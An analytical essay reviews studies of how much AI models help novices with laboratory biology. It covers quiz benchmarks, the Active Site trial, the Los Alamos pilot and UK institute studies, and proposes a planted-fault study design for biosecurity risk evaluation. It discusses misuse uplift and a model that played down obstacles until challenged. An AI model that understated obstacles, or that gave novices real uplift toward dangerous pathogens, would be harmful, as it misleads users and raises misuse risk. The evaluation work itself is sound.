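Novices with the web did barely better than if they had tossed a coin for each statement. One wrote of having to "dive in" and sift through papers without any background knowledge. Another, working on the test about human pathogens, found the sources far too complex to understand and thought an LLM could have put them in simpler terms. In cases like these, the search engine finds the page but the reader can't use it, so a model that explains the page helps even though it adds no new facts.

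The study's gap of nearly 23 points between novices with and without LLMs is too large to attribute to chance in a small sample, but the LLM group's 5.5-point lead over the experts is not. The ten participants answered 60 VCT questions, with two people on each question. If half of the answers came from people with LLMs, chance alone could move that group's score by about 11 points in either direction, even before allowing for the same ten people giving all the answers. The novices also had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts.

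Results were mixed on the other tests with an expert comparison. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on human pathogens (41.3% against 31.0%) but lost to them on general molecular biology (25.3% against 32.5%). A novice with a mid-2025 model and plenty of time could probably answer written questions about as well as a specialist in a hurry. A person who would otherwise have hired that specialist for a quick opinion could save the fee. The study did not test whether someone with both would do better still, since no novice had an expert to ask.

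### What gets lost between model and user

The best models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices. A novice who copied the best model's answers would have scored 18 to 24 points higher.

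One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general set of very hard questions, on which novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that conversation with a model is valuable for less structured tasks. But some participants found questions from this set posted in full online, which could also explain the higher score.

The novices lost marks partly because they checked the models' answers. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. On a VCT question, Claude's answer to one participant allowed water in one step, while Gemini's included a warning that water might make the cells come loose, so the participant had to read other sources to settle it. Checking was sensible, and it probably helped in that case. But a beginner with poor judgement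 will sometimes check good advice and reject it, and in this study participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also judged their own answers poorly, and those with LLMs who reported being 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models helped mainly by correcting major errors, which they estimate was 37 percentage points more common in responses with LLMs. That would be interesting for troubleshooting, but the interval runs from 6 to 67 points. The estimate also relies on LLMs' labels of participants' notes. In the condition without LLMs, 22% of participants were labelled as having had a request refused by an LLM, so the labels must be quite noisy. The same caution applies to the widely repeated figure that nearly 90% of participants had no difficulty with safeguards, which counts people whose notes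 gave no sign of difficulty.

Scale Labs concludes in its own summary that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability. The clearest demonstration is a medical trial described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The trial randomised 1,298 participants. Each read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used an LLM, and the others used their usual sources, such as a web search or their own judgement.

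The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them made no better decisions than people using their usual sources. The measured marginal uplift was therefore about zero.

The researchers identified three problems. Participants often didn't know which details to give the model and left out some that it needed. Small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers. Participants also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which were often mixed in the same reply.

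An invented calculation shows how quickly such losses add up. Suppose a user includes the important details 60% of the time. The model's reply then contains the right suggestion in 90% of cases, but in only 30% if the details are missing. When the right suggestion is there, the user acts on it 60% of the time. Her chance of success is

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 0.6 ≈ 40%

If the user would have had a 40% chance of success with a search engine, a model that is right nine times in ten has added nothing. If the model were right every time it had the details, her chance would rise only to 43%. If it asked for missing details, so that it had them 90% of the time, her chance would rise to 50%. With the original model, a user who could pick out the right suggestion 90% of the time would have a 59% chance. A benchmark that supplies all the details and marks the reply would detect only the first of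 these improvements, which is the smallest.

Newer models may lose less in this way, for example if they ask more questions before they answer. But even with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The model gave optimistic plans and played down real obstacles until someone objected, then readily revised its plans. Some Anthropic scientists who tried it also found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that would get useful replies.

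### When a failed retry gives feedback

Participants in the Oxford trial made one decision and never found out whether it was right, whereas the student with the dying cells learns within two days. This could change the result considerably, because she doesn't have to recognise the right suggestion if she can try them all.

Suppose the model gives a user three possible causes and a search gives her ten. Both lists include the true cause, but she can't tell which one it is, and she tests one cause at a time.

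| Retries she can afford | Fault fixed using the model's list | Fault fixed using the search list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% | 23 points |
| 3 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

With one retry, roughly what someone in the medical trial had, the model adds 23 points. With three it adds 70, and with ten the only difference it makes is to the time taken. Feedback can therefore make the model's addition larger or smaller than a one-answer test would suggest, depending on how many times the person can fail and try again. People who argue that laboratory work lets users correct an AI's mistakes can easily forget that feedback also helps the person using a search engine.

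The example also assumes that the true cause is on the model's list. A short list is useful only if that is usually true. If the cause is missing, all three retries fail, and she uses up six days and three batches of cells before she turns to the search results.

Feedback helps less when details are missing. People in the Oxford trial had the information in their scenario but failed to pass it on, whereas someone in a laboratory may never have noticed it, as with the student's late timer. Each failed retry would show her that something was still wrong, but not why. A good adviser might eventually ask her to describe the step second by second, or to film it. A written test with one question and one answer doesn't measure whether a model would suggest this.

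Failures can also mislead her. If two things are wrong and the model correctly identifies the first, her cells will probably still die, and she may conclude that the advice was wrong and undo the correction. A novice is more likely to make this mistake than someone who notices that the cells died later than before or looked different. On a written test, the model would get credit for the correct diagnosis immediately.

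Finally, someone has to do the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares Zhang and colleagues' results with the 2025 laboratory trial and concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It also describes a case neither study tested, in which a novice plans an experiment with AI and trained staff or robots carry it out. High scores on diagnostic questions would matter more to that novice than to the student, although the novice would have to rely on what the staff chose to report instead of seeing the cells die, as the student would.

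## Laboratory trials with an internet-only group

Written tests don't measure how well a person at the bench can follow the advice, see whether the cells live and try again. Very few researchers have compared beginners in a real laboratory who had an AI model with those who had only the web. By far the largest such trial took place in the summer of 2025.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. About half had a background in biological subjects, so they probably knew some of the vocabulary even if they had hardly used the instruments. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM group and 76 to the internet-only group. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in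 all.

Participants had five tasks, all with harmless materials. The first, a warm-up, was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The next three were the core tasks: keeping human cells alive through three moves to fresh flasks, joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings, and getting cells to produce a virus that causes no disease and can't multiply by itself. Together, the core tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task was to measure how much of a particular RNA a sample contained.

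The cell-culture task resembles what the student with the dying cells was trying to do, but participants had less guidance than she did. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocol and, apart from safety training, no lessons on the equipment. They had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked, and had to work out for themselves why an attempt had failed. Participants in the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI didn't have to do this. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

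The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for roughly the last two weeks. The companies' safety filters were off. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before they were randomly assigned to groups, and both groups could use the web. The organisers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group. Four members of that group admitted using AI at least once, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

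Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks, and the trial paper gives the ratios.

| Task | LLM group | Internet-only group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
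| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. The result is based on four people in the LLM group and five in the internet-only group.

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit, at 68.8% with AI against 55.3% with the internet only (p = 0.059). The test was one-sided, meaning it could only detect a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give a p-value closer to 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference on the one-sided test (p = 0.025), but these people were no longer a random sample. Similar numbers left each group, which is reassuring, though they may have left for different reasons.

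After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, since several noisy results that mostly point the same way can be more informative than any one of them. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. I find this the most useful single estimate from the trial, although a post hoc analysis deserves less weight than a registered one.

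A ratio of 1.4 on each of three independent tasks would compound to 2.7. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). One reason is presumably that the core sequence includes DNA assembly, where the LLM group did slightly worse. Another is that the model allows for some people being better at every task.

### What so few finishers can show

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given the study 90% power.

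Their guess for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right (53% expected, 55% observed), but they were far too optimistic about the other two core tasks. They expected 58.5% to succeed at DNA assembly without AI, and 18% did. For virus production, they expected 42% to succeed, and 12% did.

Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even for an odds ratio of 3, about what the researchers had planned for, the chance was 73%. Five people finished in the internet-only group and four in the LLM group. The LLM group would have needed about 13 finishers for a statistically significant result.

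In a survey accompanying the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial's interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so a 15-point gain looks very unlikely. The interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62, however, so AI could still have more than doubled a very small chance of completion.

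METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and had a researcher on the trial, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable given the difference between the groups. The low baseline would also be a reasonable basis for revising those estimates, since people had disagreed about how much novices could do with the web alone. About one in fifteen people in the internet-only group completed the three tasks in 156 hours, with free equipment and materials.

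### Getting further and getting there sooner

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all except the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. A model that accounts for this order gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

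The LLM group's lead in cell culture also gave it an advantage in virus production, because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try the later task. In the LLM group, 14 of the 53 eligible people produced the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 in the internet-only group (21%). At the internet-only group's rate, the LLM group would have had about 11 successes, so roughly half of its lead in virus production may come from having more people with living cells. This split is rough because the people who pass cell culture with AI may differ from those who pass without it.

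The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. This average counts participants who never succeeded roughly as having taken all eight weeks, so the six days reflect both a higher success rate and faster work by those who succeeded. Successful participants in the LLM group typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet-only group. This difference is the trial's closest thing to a direct measure of troubleshooting, but it could mean either that AI users found their mistakes sooner or that they made fewer to begin with.

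### How people used the models

Members of the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and searched the web less than the other group. Yet in the exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey skills such as keeping a culture sterile or judging whether cells look healthy better than text does. But the LLM group could choose between models from three companies, so its mentions of AI may have been divided among several models, while all mentions of video went to one site. Compared with the other group, the LLM group also did best on cell culture, where video ought to help most. Both groups could watch the same videos, so if the lead is real, it reflects a benefit beyond what YouTube provides.

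Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that a model would have helped.

One explanation is that beginners used the models badly. METR points out that 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help with troubleshooting. The true share may be lower, because the image counts leave out Claude, whose logs did not include uploaded files. But neither the number of images nor the amount of text people exchanged with the models predicted success at cell culture. Heavier users did a little better, but the interval is so wide that heavy use might have made no difference or more than doubled the odds of success.

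Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were a better predictor. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The LLM group had about 1.8 times the odds of the internet-only group. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average and had only the web may therefore have done about as well as an average scorer with the best models of mid-2025.

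### Nobody to ask

Participants in both groups could read forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging. Staff gave no technical advice, and participants were not allowed to study for the tasks at home. The trial therefore measures what AI adds to written sources and videos, but it doesn't measure what AI adds to human help.

In the terms used for hired experts, q was zero and m was close to 1. The trial's internet-only group resembles the person with search and a forum archive in the example of a hundred faults. The model adds 27 fixes for that person, but 8 for a person with search, an active forum and a hired expert. On this reasoning, the trial overstates what AI adds for anyone who has people to ask, because a colleague would have solved some of the problems the model solved.

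However, a colleague who corrected people's technique could also make the model's advice more useful. Most people in both groups failed at DNA assembly and virus production. If poor technique caused many of those failures, the model may have given good advice that its users couldn't carry out properly.

Suppose a project needs a sound plan and good technique. A beginner working alone has a 50% chance of a sound plan and a 10% chance of good enough technique. AI would raise the chance of a sound plan to 70%. A colleague would raise the chance of a sound plan to 65% and the chance of good enough technique to 60%. Adding AI to the colleague's help would then raise the chance of a sound plan to 75%.

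| | Finishes without AI | Finishes with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 1.4 |
| With a colleague | 39% | 45% | 6 points | 1.15 |

A colleague reduces the relative benefit of AI, because both help with the plan. But the gain from AI in percentage points triples, because a good plan is much more likely to succeed with a colleague's help. A colleague might also recognise bad AI advice before anyone acts on it, which would increase both figures.

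The trial's ratio is probably too high for people who have someone to ask, while its difference could be too high or too low. The difference usually matters most for a decision about harm, so an evaluator can't assume from the trial that AI adds less for everyone with better resources.

The baseline fits much better for a person who dares not ask anybody for help. Even for that person, the trial was easier than a real project because the laboratory was already set up, the right materials were in the inventory, and the tasks didn't have to be joined together. If AI can't help with these missing stages, including them would shrink the difference between the two groups' success rates but leave the ratio unchanged. Someone with a year instead of eight weeks would have a better chance with or without AI, and might gain less from being six days faster.

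### Why the AI users failed at DNA assembly

DNA assembly was the only task where the LLM group did worse. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and the trial's records counted 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 produced what the task asked for, so most of the failures at first seemed to be due to poor laboratory technique.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, dated 6 November. The analysts checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and read their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and only 29 people had used a workable combination and method in that attempt.

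| What happened to the 77 people in the LLM group | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used an unworkable combination or method in their last attempt | 31 |
| Used a workable combination and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials succeeded, or 21%. On the new count, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the failures were partly due to the models' mistakes and not only to a lack of manual skill. That seems right for this task, though technique still mattered a great deal, since 17 people failed even with a workable plan.

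The 31 people with an unworkable plan also provide evidence about troubleshooting. Participants chose their materials at a computer, where one would expect a model to help most, and could try again as often as time allowed. Yet these people were still using a plan that could not succeed in their last attempt. Some may have made only one attempt. The others had seen the plan fail, and neither they nor the model had traced the failure to the plan. This is an easy mistake for beginners, who have good reason to doubt their own technique, because a failed result may look much the same whether the plan or the technique is at fault.

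The new counts are only for the LLM group, so they don't explain why it did no better than the internet-only group. Fourteen of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, which is compatible with different explanations depending on how many had workable plans. If the same check of their notebooks found 34 workable plans, their success rate at the bench would also be 41%, and the AI users' slight disadvantage would come entirely from their plans. If it found only 20, the bench success rate without AI would be 70%, which would mean that AI helped people plan but something else held the AI users back later.

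Some evidence favours the first. Hong and colleagues found that AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. But that comparison uses the original coding, which the notebooks showed was too lenient for at least one group. Until someone applies the stricter coding to both groups, the analysis explains why AI users failed, but it doesn't show whether people without AI failed for the same reasons.

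Rodriguez and colleagues also say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle poorly written prompts much better. They therefore expect that a future trial might find more uplift.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, and would have raised the risk ratio from 0.85 to about 1.75. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that people who chose badly would have been as good at the bench as people who chose well, when carefulness probably helps with both. It also assumes that every user would have asked for the better advice and followed it. In the Oxford medical trial, the models could produce the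 right answer, but their users still did no better than other people.

The improvement with poor prompts may be the more important of the two claims, since beginners often write poor prompts. A model that answers correctly only when the question is well phrased mainly helps people who already know how to phrase it.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial that did include some human help. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a model older than the best ones in the Active Site trial. Over three days, each person tried to get a common laboratory bacterium to produce proinsulin, the substance from which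 the body makes insulin. The researchers supplied everything the task required, and an expert gave brief guidance to anyone in either group who got stuck.

| | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, a lead as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers say the pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, though they consider the results consistent with uplift.

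The gap between the groups narrowed from two people to one after the second attempt. Expert guidance may have replaced some of the model's help, or people may have learned from a failed attempt what to do next, but the change could also be due to luck. The researchers thought the task was too easy to separate the groups well, and that their own help might have made it look easier than it was.

The pilot is more informative about how AI advice goes wrong, in two ways that a consultant in the room would have avoided. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. This caused a good deal of confusion because beginners couldn't tell whether the button was missing or they had failed to find it. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but its answers were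 so long that some people said reading them slowed their work.

### The UK institute's studies

The most positive results come from the UK AI Security Institute. In one of its studies, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, using either AI models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

It is easy to misread, however. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* turned the odds ratio into "almost five times more likely". That would be about right only if hardly anybody could write a feasible protocol without AI. The institute does not give the success rates, and the same odds ratio could describe quite different results:

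| Feasible protocols with the internet alone | Feasible protocols with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

In this example, the gain ranges from 15 to 34 percentage points, and it is smallest where the ratio is largest.

Transformer also says that the institute tested this ability in a real laboratory. According to the institute, it scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where any protocol scoring below five lacks at least one essential component. It then tried a selection of protocols in a laboratory to check the scale. These tests support the scoring, but they don't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

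The institute reports that beginners who had an LLM managed some difficult laboratory procedures in its internal studies, but it gives no success rates and mentions no comparison group. People without AI can also succeed at hard tasks, as five members of Active Site's internet-only group did, so the institute's statement is compatible with a large marginal uplift or none.

The institute found a link between heavier use of the model and success, but this link did not appear clearly in the Active Site trial. The two results may not conflict, because the trial's interval is wide enough to include a strong link.

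### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement disappears once one compares similar outcomes.

| Study | AI models | Human help | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | None | Three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | None | Cell culture | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | An expert, when stuck | Proinsulin procedure, two attempts | 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without |
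| UK AI Security Institute | Frontier models, not named | Not described | Feasible written protocol | Odds 4.7 times higher with AI |

The large effect the institute found was for writing protocols. A model can write most of a protocol by itself, so the user mainly has to ask for it and pass it on. In the laboratory, the user also has to carry out the protocol, and each stage that AI doesn't improve reduces the benefit visible at the end. Active Site's results show the same pattern. More AI users got started, and they reached more of the intermediate steps, but they did not finish more often.

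The kind of task also matters. Cell culture and the proinsulin procedure are both fairly standard routines, which models can explain well. In the conversations from the Active Site trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. DNA assembly required the model to analyse particular sequences and recommend particular materials, and it often got these wrong. The same models might have shown a modest benefit in a trial of only routine procedures and none in a trial of tasks like DNA assembly.

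Differences between the models probably explain less. The Los Alamos pilot used an older model than the Active Site trial but got a slightly better-looking result. If progress in AI were the reason, the newer model's result should have looked better. Chance alone could explain the difference. The pilot's four successes against three give a ratio of 1.33, close to Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.4, but with five people in each group that agreement means little.

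So far, the evidence on whether newer models would change these results comes from the models' answers, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which beginners used 2026 models. Trials are bound to lag behind model releases, since four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, but most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model for participants would be straightforward.

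## Designing a study that includes human help

All participants in the Los Alamos pilot could ask a person for technical advice, but none in the Active Site trial could. Because neither study varied the human help, neither shows how it changes what AI adds. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of this kind. They found that the resources allowed to groups without AI varied widely, from only basic internet search in some studies to human experts in others. Comparing what AI adds across such studies is hard because the tasks and participants differ too. A single study with several baselines would avoid this problem.

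The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented unless a named study supplies them.

### Planting the faults

In a planted-fault test, evaluators introduce a known fault into a harmless task and record whether participants find and fix it. They might set an incubator a few degrees too cold, put the wrong resistor in a circuit, or list a three-minute step as six minutes in a protocol for loosening cells. Because the evaluators know the cause, they can tell whether a participant found it, fixed the problem by luck, or gave up one step before finding it.

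*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows why it helps to know the correct answers in advance. Five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 published papers, sometimes with an AI agent. The agent helped them finish sooner and recover from obstacles, but the researchers couldn't assess whether the reproductions were correct because they had no verified results for comparison.

Electronics would suit such a test, because a participant can retest a circuit in minutes and get through ten faults in a few days. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of people repairing analog circuits with AI, identifies two difficulties for people working alone: novices lack experience, and anyone can run out of working memory. Both difficulties presumably also arise in a biology laboratory.

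However, a study with only fast tasks would make forums look nearly useless, because someone whose test takes ten minutes could retry 90 times during a 15-hour wait for a reply. The study therefore needs some slow tasks, even though they limit how many faults each person can attempt.

The first stage of troubleshooting is noticing that something is wrong, and participants who already know this skip that stage. Evaluators can restore it by including some set-ups that work properly and telling participants that they have done so. Faults of technique are harder to reproduce, because an evaluator can plant a fault in a material, an instrument or an instruction, but not in how a participant works. A mistake like the student's late timer would have to happen on its own, so observers should also record the faults that participants introduce.

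Evaluators will also tend to plant faults they can easily think of, and a model may be best at diagnosing those. Taking faults from records of real failures, such as the notebooks of earlier trials, would reduce this bias.

Researchers cannot ethically test harmful projects, so they must also be able to draw conclusions about them from harmless substitutes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how similar tasks are, and trusting a substitute only if results on it predict results on similar tasks. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so a substitute could pass and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would still have to judge whether findings from harmless tasks apply to harmful ones.

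### Six groups

Evaluators randomly assign participants to one of three sets of resources: search, search plus a staffed forum, or search plus four hours of a specialist's time. Half of the people with each set also get an AI model, which makes six groups.

The forum staff delay each reply by a time drawn from records of real forums, and they leave some questions without a useful answer, as happens on those forums. Neither the staff nor the specialists know which faults the evaluators planted. Each of them should also see any given fault only a few times, because a specialist seeing the same cold incubator for the tenth time will diagnose it in seconds.

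AI advice can easily reach people who are not supposed to have it. If all participants shared a forum, someone could post a model's answer where people without AI would read it, so the two forum groups need separate forums. The specialists have to work without AI, or their clients will get AI advice second-hand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions that Anthropic has defined a control group's resources as "2023 level online resources", which excludes most AI-written pages but also everything else published since. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest issuing restricted laptops, scheduling the groups at different times, and letting people admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

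The AI model should also stay the same throughout. One interviewee noticed that nominally the same model was refusing many more requests than it had when the team was planning its study.

The six groups allow these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Search with AI, minus search | Marginal uplift for someone with nobody to ask |
| Forum with AI, minus forum | Marginal uplift for someone who can post questions |
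| Specialist with AI, minus specialist | Marginal uplift for someone who can hire help |
| Forum or specialist, minus search | What human help adds without AI |
| Search with AI, minus specialist | Whether the model could replace the specialist |
| AI's gain with a specialist, minus its gain with search | Whether a specialist makes AI more or less useful |

The specialist groups have no forum in this design, so that the fourth row shows what each kind of human help adds separately. To estimate marginal uplift for a person with every resource, evaluators would have to give these groups a forum too.

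*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting such results, stating each claim with its population, task, outcome, counterfactual and period. Under this template, the first three rows of the table would become three claims about the same model that differ only in the counterfactual.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone. For planted faults, evaluators could give the model a full description of the symptoms, written by somebody who knows the task, and see whether it identifies the cause. If the model succeeds much more often than its users do, much of its ability is getting lost in the conversation or during the hands-on work.

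### What to record

The main outcome is whether the participant fixed the fault. Evaluators should count a fault as fixed only if the task now works and the participant has corrected or replaced whatever the evaluators planted. Otherwise a lucky workaround would count as a diagnosis. Evaluators should still record workarounds separately, since someone who only wants a result may not care how they got it.

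Time matters to anyone with a deadline. People who never fix a fault should count as having used all the time allowed, because averaging only those who succeed would make a source look fast if it solved only easy faults. The number of attempts matters because each one uses up materials.

Evaluators rarely count wrong fixes, meaning changes that do not address the real cause, although these are easy to identify when the faults are planted. A wrong fix wastes an attempt and may also introduce a second fault. If participants also note where each idea came from, evaluators can see whether the model's mistakes are worse than a forum's, and how often people undo a correct change because a second fault hid its effect.

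Since every group works on faults from the same collection, evaluators can also estimate the overlap between sources.

Users may also learn things from a model that they retain when they no longer have it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested this with novices learning to diagnose lung cancer. It randomly assigned them to have AI help during a 25-minute workshop, during the later task, during both or during neither, to separate AI's value as a trainer from its value as a tool. A troubleshooting study could take the model away for the last two faults. The result would be relevant to misuse, because closing a user's account halfway through a project achieves less if they have already learned what they needed.

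### Measuring AI help in expert hours

The expert-hour equivalent is the number of hours of a paid specialist's advice that would raise success as much as access to the AI model does. To estimate it, evaluators give several groups different amounts of expert time, fit a curve to their success rates, and find the number of hours at which the curve matches the AI group's success rate.

In the example of a hundred faults, a person with search fixes 40, and adding the model raises this to 70. Suppose that adding a specialist instead gives these results:

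| Expert hours | Faults fixed per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 54 |
| 4 | 62 |
| 8 | 70 |

The figures follow the curve

faults fixed = 40 + 35 × (1 − e^(−h/4))

where h is the number of hours. The curve climbs quickly at first and levels off at 75, because some faults defeat the specialist however long he works on them. It reaches 70 at about 7.8 hours, so the model is worth roughly one day of a specialist's time.

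A figure in hours is easier to grasp than a difference in percentage points, and a decision-maker can compare it with what specialists charge. But it is less precise than it looks. With 110 people working on ten faults each, the AI group's success rate would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. On the curve, a range of 65.5% to 74.5% corresponds to about 5 to 17 hours, and that ignores any error in the curve itself. If the AI group's success rate were 76%, no number of hours would match it.

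The equivalent in expert hours also means little when advice can't replace practice. Suppose a task needs a steady hand, and people succeed 20% of the time with no advice, 21% with two expert hours, 21% with eight, and 21% with AI. Two hours and eight hours both match the AI, but only because neither helps much. Evaluators should then report that advice made little difference, without converting it into hours. If they let the specialist stand beside the participant and correct her movements, success rates may start to rise with more hours, but those hours would include coaching as well as advice.

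Help from a specialist and help from a model can be equivalent on a well-defined measure without being interchangeable. Eight hours with a specialist and access to a model might each help a person fix 70 faults, but not the same 70, so a person with both would fix more. How much an hour helps also depends on the specialist's expertise. More time with its virologist would not have given Aum Shinrikyo the expertise of the bacteriologist it lacked.

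Measuring the curve would also require 330 more people and up to 1,210 more hours of specialists' time, because it would add groups with one, two and eight hours of help to the original six groups.

### Weighting results by actor

The study produces a separate marginal uplift for each set of resources. For one overall figure, evaluators can weight these by how common each type of actor is:

overall uplift = sum over actor types of (share of that type × marginal uplift over its own resources)

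Suppose that 60% of the people attempting harmful projects have search alone, 30% have search and forums, and 10% have everything. In the hundred-fault example, the average is

0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 23 + 0.1 × 8 = 25.7

so the model adds about 26 fixed faults per hundred for the average actor. But the average actor may not do the average amount of harm. People who can hire specialists may also have more money and larger aims. If a success by someone with everything causes 18 times as much harm as a success by someone with search alone, and a success by a forum user causes twice as much, the shares of expected harm become 20%, 20% and 60%. The weighted average is then

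0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 23 + 0.6 × 8 = 15.4

The average falls only because it now gives more weight to people whom the model helps less, not because the model has become less dangerous. With harm weights, the 10% of actors who have everything account for 31% of the harm the model adds, compared with 3% if every success counts equally.

Both averages are also for single faults, but someone who wants to cause harm has to finish a project. The next table applies the same success rates to a project with six independent faults.

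| Resources | Share of actors | Share of expected harm | AI's addition per 100 faults | AI's addition to the chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 20% | 30 | 11.4 points |
| Search and forums | 30% | 20% | 23 | 13.6 points |
| Everything | 10% | 60% | 8 | 14.9 points |
| Average by number of actors | | | 25.7 | 12.4 points |
| Average by expected harm | | | 15.4 | 13.9 points |

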